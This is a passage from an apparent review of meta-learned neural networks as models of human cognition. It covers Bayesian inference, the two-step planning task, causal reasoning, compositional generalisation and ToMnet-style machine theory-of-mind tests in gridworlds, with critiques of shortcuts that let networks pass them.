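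Mikulik and colleagues also compared the computations of meta-learned networks with those of optimal Bayesian agents. To predict a biased coin, an optimal agent only needs to count heads and tails. They trained a separate network to translate the internal states of one agent into those of the other, then checked whether the translated states produced the same outputs. Translating the meta-learned network's states into the optimal agent's worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed. They suspect that the networks retain unnecessary details. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same count but may leave a network in different states. This is good evidence that the networks' computations match those of an ideal Bayesian agent, but it doesn't show that they match people's.

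*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that ideal Bayesian agents maximize only the average payoff and treat unknown odds as if they were known, while people are sensitive to risk and dislike unknown odds. Changing the meta-training made agents sensitive to both risk and unknown odds.

The networks are also optimal only for the tasks they trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on pairs of machines whose payout probabilities always added up to one, the agents learned to exploit this and then did worse on pairs without that relationship. The number of different training tasks matters too. *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, an essay by an AI researcher, describes an experiment by Raventós and Paul in which a network trained on few tasks behaved as if no others existed. Once the number of different training tasks passed a certain point, the network abruptly began to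 handle new tasks from the same family almost optimally.

### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish planning from habit. The version that Wang and colleagues used in 2016 is like a choice between two buttons that lead to two rooms. Button A leads to room 1 on 75 per cent of trials and to room 2 on the rest, and button B does the opposite. One room gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The more rewarding room changes between episodes, but the buttons' probabilities stay the same.

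A model-free learner keeps a score for each button and raises that score when pressing the button leads to a reward. A model-based learner, or planner, has a model of where each button leads and chooses the one most likely to reach the better room.

Suppose on the first trial the subject presses B, lands in room 1 against the odds, and gets a reward. The model-free learner presses B again because it worked. The planner raises its estimate of the probability that room 1 is the rich one from 50 to 90 per cent, and A usually leads there. Pressing A now gives a 66 per cent chance of a reward, compared with 34 per cent for B, so the planner switches to A.

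| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeats the choice | repeats the choice |
| Rare transition, reward | repeats the choice | switches |
| Common transition, no reward | switches | switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | switches | repeats the choice |

Real subjects only tend to follow these patterns, so researchers measure how often a subject repeats its choice in each of the four cases. If only the reward affects this rate, they infer model-free learning. If the effect of the reward reverses after a rare transition, they infer planning.

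The meta-learned network showed the planner's pattern, although a model-free algorithm had trained its weights. In 2018, Wang and Kurth-Nelson found the pattern again in eight training runs on a similar task, and it resembled published data from rats. In the one network they analysed for reward prediction errors, the differences between the rewards it expected and received, these errors closely followed the predictions of a model-based algorithm and were unrelated to those of a model-free one.

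### Agents that only look like planners

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already described two agents that produce the planner's pattern without planning. The "reward-as-cue" agent learns four habits:

- After a reward in room 1, press A.
- After a reward in room 2, press B.
- After no reward in room 1, press B.
- After no reward in room 2, press A.

These habits reproduce the planner's column exactly, yet the agent never considers where a button leads. The more sophisticated "latent-state" agent keeps a running estimate of which room is currently rich and has a fixed habit of pressing A if it is room 1 and B if it is room 2.

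Looking at the effect of several past trials, not just the last, distinguishes the reward-as-cue agent from a planner. The reward-as-cue agent's choices depend only on the last trial, while a planner's also depend on earlier ones, with older trials counting less. The latent-state agent also uses older trials, so this analysis cannot distinguish it from a planner. Akam and colleagues could tell those two apart only by fitting a mathematical model of each strategy to the full record of choices and comparing the fits.

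The problem partly results from an attempt to improve the task. In the original version, planning earns hardly any extra reward. Akam and colleagues' simulated planner won a reward on 55.7 per cent of trials and their model-free learner on 55.8 per cent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning did not improve accuracy. Akam and colleagues then simulated a simplified version with clearer odds, in which the planner won 64.9 per cent and the model-free learner 59.4 per cent. But clearer odds also make the location of the last reward a better guide to the next choice, so strategies that imitate planning earn more too. The latent-state agent did about as well as the planner.

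Wang and colleagues acknowledged the objection in 2016 and suspected that their network worked in something like the way it described. In 2018, Wang and Kurth-Nelson added an analysis of several past trials, which they say rules out an alternative model-free mechanism. This kind of analysis can rule out the reward-as-cue agent but not the latent-state agent.

Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, addressed this gap by training recurrent networks on a two-step task and fitting models of all these strategies to the networks' choices. The planning and latent-state models fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model correctly predicted how the probability of each choice changed from trial to trial. With more training, the networks came closer to that model. Only a conference abstract reports these results, but they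 are the most direct evidence here about which strategy the networks learn.

The result also fits the Bayesian argument. Meta-training rewards an agent for inferring whatever varies between episodes. In the 2016 task only the rich room varied, so a network gained nothing by continuing to infer where the buttons led. A later animal study, *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, avoids this by occasionally reversing the buttons, so a fixed habit for each rich room stops working. This is a better test, though a network trained on many reversals could in principle learn a habit for each of the four combinations of button mapping and rich room.

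The same doubt applies to people. According to that study, people with extensive training on the task still show the planner's pattern when distracted by a second task, which normally disrupts planning.

### Causal reasoning

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an agent can reason about causes or knows only correlations, by comparing what it infers from observing something with what it infers from making it happen. For example, people who exercise may have healthier hearts partly because they are younger. If you see that someone exercises, you can infer something about their age, but making someone exercise does not change how old they are. An agent that knows only correlations will confuse the two cases.

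In each episode, the agent was given a new system of five variables, one of them hidden, in which some variables raised or lowered others. It had four steps to gather information. Then the program forced one visible variable to −5, and the agent chose a visible variable and received its value as the reward. On average, choosing at random earns −1.25 and avoiding the forced variable earns 0. To do better, an agent has to predict how the change will affect the other variables. The researchers froze the agents' weights and tested them on 408 systems whose structures had not appeared in training.

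In the first experiment, the agent could ask to see a case in which a particular variable happened to be 5, but could not set the variable itself. Dasgupta and colleagues compared it with a baseline calculated from the exact correlations between all the variables, which treated the forced value as an ordinary observation. The agent earned more than this baseline, but only when the forced variable had a cause within the system. This is the only situation in which treating the value as forced rather than observed changes the answer.

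In the second experiment, the agent could set variables itself. This helped only slightly overall (p = 0.06), but clearly helped when the forced variable shared a hidden cause with another variable. Observation alone generally cannot resolve such cases.

The third experiment tested counterfactual reasoning. Agents had to identify which variable would have been highest on the previous step if the program had forced a different one. To do this, they had to work out the random noise on that step and carry it over. Agents that could do so earned more than agents without access to the noise, but only when several variables would otherwise have tied for the highest value. In all three experiments, agents that chose which variables to examine did better than those that examined them at random.

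These comparisons make it unlikely that the agents relied on correlations alone. But they may have relied on the fact that every variable in the training systems had the same amount of noise. Suppose one variable raises another one-for-one and neither has any other cause. When the cause is 5, the effect is also about 5. When the effect is 5, the cause is only about 2.5 on average, because half of the variation in the effect is its own noise. An agent that has learned how much noise to expect can therefore tell cause from effect by the size of the numbers. This inference is valid in these systems, but it could fail in systems where the amount of noise varies.

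*What cognitive science can learn from AI* reports related work by its author on agents that learned causal strategies. Their ability to apply these strategies to new kinds of causal relationship depended on how varied the causal structures in their training were.

### Shape bias and differences between training runs

The shape-bias study by Ritter and colleagues tested networks on learning a word from one example. The network received two labelled pictures, one matching a third picture in shape and the other matching it in colour, and had to give the third picture one of the two labels. In one set, the third picture was a silver tuning fork, the shape match was a black tuning fork, and the colour match was a silver guitar capo. A network based on an image classifier called Inception chose the shape match 68 per cent of the time on a psychologist's photographs and 97 per cent on pictures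 the team found online. This large gap shows that the result depends on the pictures as well as the network.

The team also tested Matching Networks, which are meta-learned. During training, the labels were repeatedly reassigned to different categories, so the networks had to learn them from the examples provided each time instead of memorising them. These networks also showed a shape bias, which closely followed that of the Inception network that supplied their input. The bias therefore seems to have come mainly from ordinary image-recognition training rather than from learning how to learn.

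Its strength differed between runs and also fluctuated during training. A researcher who tests a single trained copy may therefore be measuring a peculiarity of that copy, like a psychologist who tests only one child. This is a reason to repeat the training and report the spread of results, as Wang and Kurth-Nelson did with their 50 runs of Harlow's task.

### Combining words in new ways

A person who learns the verb "skip" immediately understands "skip backwards". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability, called systematic generalisation, and so are poor models of the mind. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested people and networks on the same test of this ability.

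Twenty-five people studied 14 instructions in an invented language, each paired with a row of coloured circles, and then had to produce the circles for ten new instructions. Some words stood for a colour and others for an operation. If "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, "fep" must mean "three times" and should work with other colours too. The network, a transformer (the design behind most language models), was trained on a long series of episodes, each with a new set of rules, and then tested with its weights frozen.

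| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translated each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The network's overall score is close to people's, but Lake and Baroni deliberately included wrong answers in the training, of the kinds that people give and at about the same rate. The match is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the network's errors do not show that human-like mistakes arise naturally from learning to combine words. The mix of errors also differed, since the network translated word for word far more often than people did.

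The training on rules produced a real ability. In the most systematic of ten runs, the network's single best answer to each question was correct. The meta-learned network predicted people's responses much better than a transformer trained without meta-learning, but about as well as a hand-written model that had the rules built in and made human-like errors.

Lake and Baroni also asked 29 other people to guess the meaning of seven instructions without any examples. The most common set of answers, which 59 per cent of people gave, used one circle for each word and kept the words' order. The network gave the same set 65 per cent of the time, and it predicted people's answers better than the hand-written model did. The network had trained on other participants' answers to the same instructions, so this shows that it could learn people's preferences from examples, not that it developed them on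 its own.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* looked at the order of practice. After meta-learning, a network could combine colours and animals in ways the examples had not shown. Like people, it did better when similar trials were grouped than when they were mixed. This shared effect may be stronger evidence of human-like learning than a matching error rate, provided the training tasks did not favour grouped trials.

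### Can meta-learned networks explain human thinking?

Binz and colleagues propose meta-learned networks as general models of human cognition. Psychologists already explain much behaviour by asking what an ideal Bayesian learner would do in a given environment. Binz and colleagues argue that meta-learning can explain anything a Bayesian model can, because it can approximate such a learner. It also works where the Bayesian calculation is too hard, or where nobody can write down the probabilities it needs. Researchers can limit a network's size to imitate limited mental resources, or build in what they know about the brain.

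The main objection is that the ability may come from the researcher's choice of training tasks. Dasgupta and colleagues trained agents on causal puzzles, and the agents learned to solve them. An agent trained on thousands of games like Sally's would probably learn to pass them too. This would show that such training can produce the ability, but not that children learn it the same way. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* calls this "setting your own homework". A researcher who thinks the mind uses logic designs a logic task, and then finds that a logical model does well on it.

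Training a network only on a toy version of a task can also teach it a solution that people do not use. In *A neural network walks into a lab*, Ma and Peters (2020) argue that this can happen because a simple task has many possible solutions. The latent-state strategy in the two-step task looks like an example. Ma and Peters recommend training networks first on tasks like those that shaped human minds, and only then testing them on laboratory tasks.

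Binz and colleagues' framework suggests the reply that every Bayesian model also depends on assumptions about the environment. In a Bayesian model the researcher writes these down as prior probabilities, whereas meta-learning puts them into the training tasks. In both cases researchers can compare the predictions with human behaviour and revise the assumptions if the two don't match. Binz and colleagues also distinguish two uses of meta-learning: as a theory of how people become better learners over time, and as a tool for building a learner with particular properties. The objection applies mainly to the first use. Lake and Baroni's work is an example of the second, since they say they are modelling adults' skills rather than how adults acquired them.

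This reply works only if something outside the experiment constrains the choice of training tasks. If researchers can keep changing the training until the network behaves like people, a good match is weak evidence about why people behave as they do. Measurements of the environments people live in would provide such a constraint, as would predictions about tasks that were not used to design the training. Centaur, a language model trained directly on people's choices in psychology experiments, avoids the need to invent training tasks, but it learns the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

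The essay's author wants cognitive scientists to use richer and more natural tasks. A reader commented that people bring a lifetime of varied experience to a simple laboratory test, so it can still reveal how their minds work. This is a persuasive defence of simple tests, but a network trained only on variants of the test has no such experience. For these networks, the narrow training is a bigger problem than the simple task.

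## The ToMnet experiments on predicting other agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) used meta-learning, the method from the previous section, to train a network to predict other agents. The network, ToMnet, takes in a few episodes of an unfamiliar agent's behavior and then predicts what the agent will do next. The researchers did not build in the assumption that agents have goals, make plans or see only part of their surroundings, so the network had to learn whatever regularities improved its predictions.

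### What ToMnet sees and predicts

All the experiments take place in gridworlds, which are mazes of 11 by 11 squares with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. An agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Stepping onto an object consumes it and ends the episode. Each agent has its own reward, field of view and policy (the rule for choosing actions), so two agents can behave very differently in the same maze.

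ToMnet receives the whole maze and every move as input, but not the agent's rewards, policy or field of view, or any label that identifies the agent. Its input can therefore include information about the maze that the agent lacks, which a false-belief test requires. Each training example contains some past episodes of one agent, followed by a query. The query is a new maze, sometimes with the agent's path so far, and ToMnet has to predict what the agent will do there.

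ToMnet consists of three networks that learn together:

1. The character net, f, turns each past episode τ<sub>j</sub> into a list of numbers, and ToMnet adds the lists up: e<sub>char</sub> = f(τ<sub>1</sub>) + f(τ<sub>2</sub>) + … + f(τ<sub>n</sub>).
2. The mental state net, g, does the same for the agent's path in the current maze up to the previous step: e<sub>mental</sub> = g(τ<sub>current</sub>, e<sub>char</sub>).
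3. The prediction net combines both lists with the current state of the maze, x<sub>t</sub>, and gives a probability for each possible action a: π̂(a | x<sub>t</sub>, e<sub>char</sub>, e<sub>mental</sub>).

In most of the experiments the prediction net also estimates which objects the agent will consume and where it will spend its time. For the second of these it predicts the successor representation, which gives every square s its share of the agent's future visits and counts later visits less:

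SR<sub>γ</sub>(s) = (1/Z) Σ<sub>k</sub> γ<sup>k</sup> · [1 if the agent is on s after k more steps, otherwise 0]

Z makes the shares add up to one. A γ of 0.5 puts nearly all the weight on the next few moves, while a γ of 0.99 weights the rest of the episode almost evenly. Training adjusts all three networks to raise the probability they assign to what the agent actually did.

The names "character" and "mental state" describe what the researchers hoped these parts would do. The second list will contain anything about the agent's recent path that helps with prediction, but the training doesn't require it to contain beliefs or intentions.

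### Agents that act at random

The first agents have no goals. Each chooses among the five actions with fixed probabilities, whatever the maze looks like. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of probabilities that add up to one. Its parameter α determines how uneven they are. With α = 0.01, an agent repeats one action nearly all the time, and with α = 3 it uses all five fairly often. The researchers called the agents with a given α a species, and trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species. Each past episode was a single move.

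The best possible prediction in this case follows a simple formula. If an agent has made n moves, and n<sub>a</sub> of them were action a, the probability that it does a next is

(n<sub>a</sub> + α) / (n + 5α).

Before the first move, the predicted probability of each action is 0.2. If the agent then moves left once, the probability that it moves left again is 1.01/1.05, or 0.96, with α = 0.01, and 4/16, or 0.25, with α = 3. After five left moves in a row, the two values are 0.99 and 0.40. ToMnet learned to approximate these predictions, and each network did best on the species it had trained on.

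Another ToMnet was trained on a mixture of the two species and learned to infer an agent's species as well as its individual tendencies. For example, if both species are equally common, one left move is no evidence of which species the agent belongs to, and the best estimate of the probability of a second left move is the average of 0.96 and 0.25, about 0.61. A second left move makes the repetitive species almost four times as likely as the other, and the probability of a third rises to 0.84. If the second move is different, the chance that the agent belongs to the repetitive species falls to about 5 per cent.

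Rabinowitz and colleagues say these results are unsurprising because meta-learning generally approximates Bayesian inference. The results are not evidence of theory of mind either, because the task only requires counting moves.

### Goals and costs

The next agents saw the whole maze and planned the best route through it. Each strongly preferred one of the four objects and received a small penalty for every move. From one complete episode, ToMnet could predict an agent's next move, route and final object in a new maze, and its predictions looked much like the agent's real behaviour.

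In a harder version, ToMnet was given only a single move from each of up to ten past mazes. Its predictions improved with the number of moves, but they were better than chance even with none, because it had learned how such agents generally behave. For example, it predicted that agents would leave corners. When walls shut an agent in with one object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would take it even if it preferred another, since doing so ended the episode and the penalties for moving. When the character net could output only two numbers, these numbers grouped the agents by favourite object, although ToMnet had not been given their preferences.

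Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for moving, and these agents nearly always took the nearest object. The other agents took it about a quarter of the time, when it happened to be their favourite. Since 0.2 × 1 equals 0.8 × 0.25, an unknown agent that takes the nearest object is about equally likely to be of either kind. ToMnet's predictions about such agents were accordingly tentative, and it tended to predict that they would take a nearby object again. If an agent had made a long detour to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange from anywhere in the next maze.

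Inverse planning would reach similar conclusions, but a researcher would first have to specify how costs and rewards affect a plan. ToMnet learned this from examples. But the agents it observed, like the figures in Baker and colleagues' 2009 mazes, saw everything and so could not have false beliefs.

### Three species of trained agent

For agents that could be wrong about their surroundings, the team used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They were versions of UNREAL, the agent that took the tests in Psychlab. The mazes now also contained a star. An agent earned a reward for reaching the star and another for consuming its favourite object. Consuming any other object ended the episode without a further reward. There were three species:

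- Blind agents saw nothing of the maze, but could remember their own actions and rewards.
- Sighted agents without memory saw a window of 5 by 5 squares around them and reacted to what was in it.
- Sighted agents with memory had the same window and could remember what they had seen earlier.

ToMnet was trained on 120 agents and tested on 120 others. Each set was less varied than its size suggests, because it contained only 30 separately trained networks. Each network appeared four times, with the colours of its objects exchanged so that it seemed to have a different favourite each time.

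Given a few past episodes, ToMnet could predict how an agent of each species would behave. It predicted that blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall and then turn, that agents without memory would take whatever objects they came across, and that agents with memory would explore and look for the star. The next table shows its prediction error on the 120 new agents with and without two of its parts.

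| Parts of ToMnet in use | Next action | Objects consumed | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Prediction and mental state nets | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Prediction and character nets | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

In the first column, an error of 1.12 means that ToMnet typically gave a probability of about 0.33 to the action that the agent took, and an error of 0.73 means about 0.48. Guessing evenly among the five actions would give an error of 1.61. When the researchers gave the complete network a different agent's character list, the error rose to 1.69, which is worse than guessing. When they gave it the wrong mental state list instead, the error rose to 1.20. ToMnet therefore uses both lists, but depends more on the character list. These results don't show that the mental state list represents beliefs, because the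 direction an agent has been heading would also help to predict its next move.

At first the researchers could see no order in the character lists. They then penalised the network for the amount of information in the lists, which forced it to keep only what was useful. After that, some of the numbers encoded the species and others the favourite object. The sighted agents without memory also formed two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that explored by following the walls on its right and one that followed those on its left.

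### The Sally-Anne test in a gridworld

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues made the four objects swap positions at random, with probability 0.1, whenever an agent stepped on the star. An agent with a 5 by 5 window sees two squares in each direction, so it notices changes only within that distance. If its favourite object moves out of a more distant square, the agent's next move is the same as if nothing had happened. The agents had encountered such swaps in their own training, and they corrected their course later in the episode.

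The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 sighted agents with memory and tested it on 40 others. Each test agent saw its favourite object, a blue one, and then had to walk away from it to reach the star. The agent corresponds to Sally, the blue object to the thing she left behind, and the random swap to Anne. The researchers varied the length of the walk so that the swap happened either inside or outside the agent's view.

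The design includes the equivalent of a true-belief story. An agent that sees the blue object disappear should not go back for it, while an agent that doesn't see this should. A network that always predicts a return to the old place will therefore fail, and so will one that always predicts a walk to the new place. The researchers measured how much a swap reduced the probability of turning back:

Δ = [P(back | no swap) − P(back | swap)] / P(back | no swap)

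For example, if this probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, Δ is 75 per cent. For the real agents, Δ was large when the swap happened within two squares and zero when it happened further away. ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern.

The team also tested ToMnet on ordinary mazes in which the agents moved freely. They compared its predictions for each maze with and without a swap, and it again predicted that nearby swaps would matter more. But the predicted effect did not drop sharply beyond two squares, and ToMnet predicted that some swaps would influence agents that could not have seen them. It correctly predicted that an unseen swap would change the agent's path later, even if the agent's next move stayed the same.

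Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised that the results looked the same for a version of ToMnet that had never seen objects swap places during training. This partly answers the objection that a network trained on thousands of games like Sally's would simply learn to pass them, because this version had learned only from ordinary behaviour.

### Predicting what agents believe

So far ToMnet had predicted only behaviour. To test whether it could also predict beliefs, the researchers trained the agents to report at every step where they believed each object was. A report gave the probability that the object was in each of the 121 squares and the probability that it was gone. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements. It predicted that an agent's report would change after a swap in view and mostly stay the same after one out of view, though again the predictions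 did not change sharply at the edge of the agent's view.

An agent's reports come from the same memory that guides its actions but do not influence those actions, so they are an indirect measure of what the agent acts on.

According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, this method probably won't scale in its current form, because it rests on two assumptions that fail in the real world. The first is that the observer can check its guesses against other agents' actual beliefs. People have much less access to what others believe, although they may learn something from observing their own minds. The second is that the observer can predict beliefs about everything in the world. This is feasible for five objects in a small maze, but people have beliefs about countless things, and an observer would have to infer these as needed.

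### Did ToMnet pass?

Rabinowitz and colleagues state in their abstract that ToMnet passes the Sally-Anne test. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) list this test among several that a network might solve with a shortcut. The shortcut here would use positions and distances. They stress that they have not shown that ToMnet uses it.

The suspicion is reasonable because each agent in these mazes sees only a square window around itself. When all agents have the same size window, whether they see a swap depends only on how far away it is. ToMnet could have learned that changes more than two squares away do not affect an agent's next move. A network can follow this rule without representing where the agent thinks the blue object is.

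Such a network would pass because the test measures only how much a swap changes the prediction. Suppose an agent turns back with probability 0.9 whether or not a distant swap occurs. An observer that predicts 0.3 in both cases is badly wrong, but its Δ is zero, the same as the agent's. ToMnet probably did better than this, since it predicted next moves fairly well overall, but the test would not have detected such an error.

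Most of the additional results do not exclude the distance rule:

- The ToMnet that never saw a swap in training could have learned the rule from ordinary mazes, where agents with small windows rarely respond to distant things. This result shows only that ToMnet did not need to learn the effects of swaps from examples.
- An agent whose object has moved unseen will eventually come close to the place where it was. The distance rule then predicts a reaction, so it can also explain why ToMnet expected the agent to change its path later.
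- The predicted belief reports do say where an agent thinks an object is. But ToMnet learned to produce them from the agents' own reports, which supplied the right answers. They do not show that it uses beliefs to predict actions, or that it would have found the concept by itself.

The soft boundary weakly supports the rule. All the agents in that experiment had the same window, so a network that had learned what they could see should have predicted no immediate reaction to a swap three squares away. A gradual decline looks more like a learned association between distance and influence. But behaviour is an imperfect guide to what an agent has seen, since agents with larger windows often noticed a swap and were slow to act on it.

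The best evidence against a fixed distance rule comes from an experiment in which the agents had windows of different sizes, from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 squares. An agent with the largest window can see a swap three squares away, but an agent with the smallest cannot. ToMnet was not given the agents' window sizes, yet it predicted different reactions to the same kind of change. It must have learned something about each agent's vision from its past behaviour and used this to predict its behaviour in a new maze. ToMnet's character lists clearly separated the blind agents and those with the smallest window from the rest, but hardly distinguished 7 by 7 from 9 by 9.

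An adjustable rule could still explain this result. ToMnet might estimate how far an agent sees and then ignore all changes beyond that distance. That would require inferring something about the agent's perception, which is more than most simple shortcuts do. But it would not amount to attributing a false belief, because the rule doesn't represent what the agent takes to be true.

Adding an opaque wall would help test whether the observer tracks what an agent can see or only its distance from the swap. If the swap happened near the agent but behind the wall, the distance rule would predict a reaction, while an observer that understood what the agent could see would not. Kano and colleagues used a barrier in a similar way with apes. The researchers could also check whether the predicted path leads to the square where the agent last saw the object, not only whether the swap changes the prediction.

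Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute the result to the training situation rather than to ToMnet's design, which they describe as straightforward. They believe an observer can learn that others act on their own beliefs about the world simply by watching competent agents that see only part of it. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that such training can teach a network which changes will affect which agents.

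### A memory model on a similar test

Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, gave a similar test to a much simpler observer based on instance-based learning, a theory of how people decide from experience. The observer stores memories that each consist of a situation, an action and its outcome. To evaluate an action, it averages the remembered outcomes and gives more weight to memories that are easy to retrieve. Apart from some random noise, the strength of a memory is

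A = ln Σ (time since each occurrence)<sup>−0.5</sup>.

Each occurrence of an event adds 1 to the sum if it happened one step ago and 0.5 if it happened four steps ago. Frequent and recent events therefore have the most influence. Nguyen and Gonzalez used standard values for the model's settings and did not tune them to their data.

The first comparison was between the model and 198 people recruited online. The people watched a reinforcement-learning agent in 20 mazes, then predicted its first move and final object in six new ones. Some mazes were harder because a worthless object lay much closer to the agent than its favourite. In simulations with 100 agents, the model predicted the final object correctly in 60 per cent of the simple mazes and 35 per cent of the hard ones. Guessing would give 25 per cent. People also did worse in the hard mazes, and their accuracy did not differ significantly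 from the model's. This doesn't establish that the two are equally accurate, and people had seen only 20 episodes while the model had seen 500.

The participants also answered questions about false beliefs, about what one person thinks another person thinks, and about spatial perspective. None of these scores correlated significantly with how well the participants predicted the agents. With only four questions per topic and six test mazes, the study could easily have missed a weak correlation. Still, predicting an agent in a maze may draw on different abilities from those psychologists measure with stories, which would be a problem for the construct validity of the approach.

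For the false-belief test, Nguyen and Gonzalez used the star and the swap from the ToMnet study, with swaps one to five squares away. The model's predictions resembled the behaviour of two kinds of learning agent, although they were significantly off for one kind when the swap was visible. The model had been given the distance of each swap, and it learned how often agents returned to the old place at each distance. Nguyen and Gonzalez conclude that it can correctly predict false beliefs, but it passed the test by using almost exactly the shortcut that Aru and colleagues suspect.

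The model also misjudged agents that moved at random. These agents often did not return to the old place after a swap that was too far away for them to see, and the model treated them as if they had seen it. An observer that took into account what the agents could see would have looked for another explanation, such as that they had no goal. No people took this test, so it is unknown whether they would make the same mistake.

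This result shows that a system can pass the basic gridworld test without representing beliefs, so ToMnet's success on the test is weak evidence that it represents them. ToMnet may have used a different method, since it received no distances and had to learn from the maze itself.

### Later observer networks

Several later networks change ToMnet's design. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes Trait-ToM, which uses the agent's past behaviour to set some of the prediction net's weights instead of giving the net a summary of the agent's character as an input. Trait-ToM predicts intentions more accurately than ToMnet.

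ToMnet compresses everything an agent has done into one short list, so it can lose details from long ago. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an observer, ToMMY, that can retrieve individual moments from memory. It also removed the observer's complete view of the world. As the agent walks through several rooms, ToMMY sees only the room the agent is in, because the light goes out when the agent leaves.

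"Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network" describes the earlier gridworld test as too easy and introduces a harder one. The agent starts in a room with keys, passes through a room with distracting objects, and finds a box whose colour tells it which key it needs. While it is away, the keys may swap places. When the agent returns, the observer can see where the keys are now. To predict where the agent will go, the observer has to remember the colour of the box and where the keys were at the start. The paper's model, ToMMY, predicted the agent's path more accurately than ToMnet, and its memory retrieval concentrated on the key room and the box room.

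This test demands more of memory than the original, but it is in one respect a weaker test of false belief. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the keys move only while the agent is away, so an observer could pass by always predicting that the agent will go to where the right key was at first. The same shortcut works in the original if the observer always names the place where Sally first hid her object. The test needs a condition in which the agent sees the keys move.

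Other researchers have used observers in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network in the style of ToMnet predicts a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, so that an agent can adapt to a new partner. The network is trained on correct labels for these intentions, which the game supplies. *ToM2Vec* (2026) includes a Sally-Anne test in which an agent watches two players in a kitchen with cupboards. The trained agent scored 0.88 over 50 runs, but it had already scored 0.74 before training. If each run counts as a pass or a fail, training added seven passes.

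Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, used text instead of mazes. They trained small language models from scratch on only Sally-Anne stories with questions about what one character believes. The models learned to answer these almost perfectly. They then asked the models what one character believes about another's belief. With three containers to choose from, accuracy ranged from 56 to 79 per cent, depending on the complexity of the story, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. On questions with a third level of belief, it ranged from 46 to 69 per cent.

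Guessing is too low a standard, because a model that ignored part of the question and answered for only one of the characters would also beat it whenever the two answers were the same. Accuracy hardly changed when the stories had four containers, which suggests that the models were not guessing, but this shortcut could produce the same pattern. A separate score for the questions on which the characters' beliefs differ would be more informative.

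Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, criticizes researchers for building such systems without defining what they were trying to build. He wants a machine's theory of mind to keep learning from experience and to start from the machine's own reasoning when it encounters someone new. ToMnet does not fully meet either condition. It updates its representation of each agent, but its weights stay fixed after training, and it has no goals or plans of its own to reason from. But these conditions come from one view of how people understand each other, and a network that failed them might still predict others well.

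Aru and colleagues recommend looking inside the networks. If a part seems to represent what another agent knows, researchers should remove it and see whether the network can still do the task. If it can, the network was using a shortcut or didn't need that part. This is hard to do with ToMnet because its internal lists of numbers may mix beliefs, goals and habits.

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem through the design of their network. The network receives the paths of simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations, including several places for the same activity. The pedestrians differ in what they like and in which places they believe are open. Every place is actually open, so a pedestrian who believes one is closed is wrong. The network has separate outputs for desires and beliefs, and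 it predicts the destination from these outputs and the current path. A researcher can therefore change the belief output and see what the network predicts.

When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's preferences, the network's predicted destinations shifted to places that suited the new preferences. Marking a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs made the network less likely to predict it as the destination, but the effects of changing beliefs were less straightforward. The network's predictions clearly depend on its belief output, whereas nobody has shown that ToMnet's predictions depend on its belief reports. But both networks learned to report beliefs by training on the correct answers, which only a simulation can provide.

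Networks can also develop separate representations of different agents without such answers. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the combined output of two simple simulated agents that responded to each other, each with a hidden internal state. The transformer kept a separate estimate of each agent's state, and the researchers could read both estimates from its activity almost perfectly. They then replaced the estimate for one agent with the estimate that would have followed from a different history. The transformer's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those expected from the new estimate, although the replacement did not work for every system they tried.

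Ehrlich and colleagues call these estimates beliefs, but they are the transformer's beliefs about the agents. The agents themselves have no beliefs about the world that could be false. The same kind of intervention on ToMnet could test whether it attributes beliefs to agents or relies on distance, which its behaviour leaves open. If researchers could find where ToMnet represents the agent's belief about the blue object's location, they could change that representation without changing the maze. An observer that attributes beliefs should then predict that the agent will go to the new location, while one that relies on distance would have no such representation to change.

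## Tests taken from research on infants

Infants cannot follow a story about Sally or answer questions about it, so psychologists measure how long infants look at events. Infants tend to look longer at surprising ones. In the violation-of-expectation method, the experimenter shows an infant the same kind of event several times, then an ending that either fits what came before or conflicts with it.

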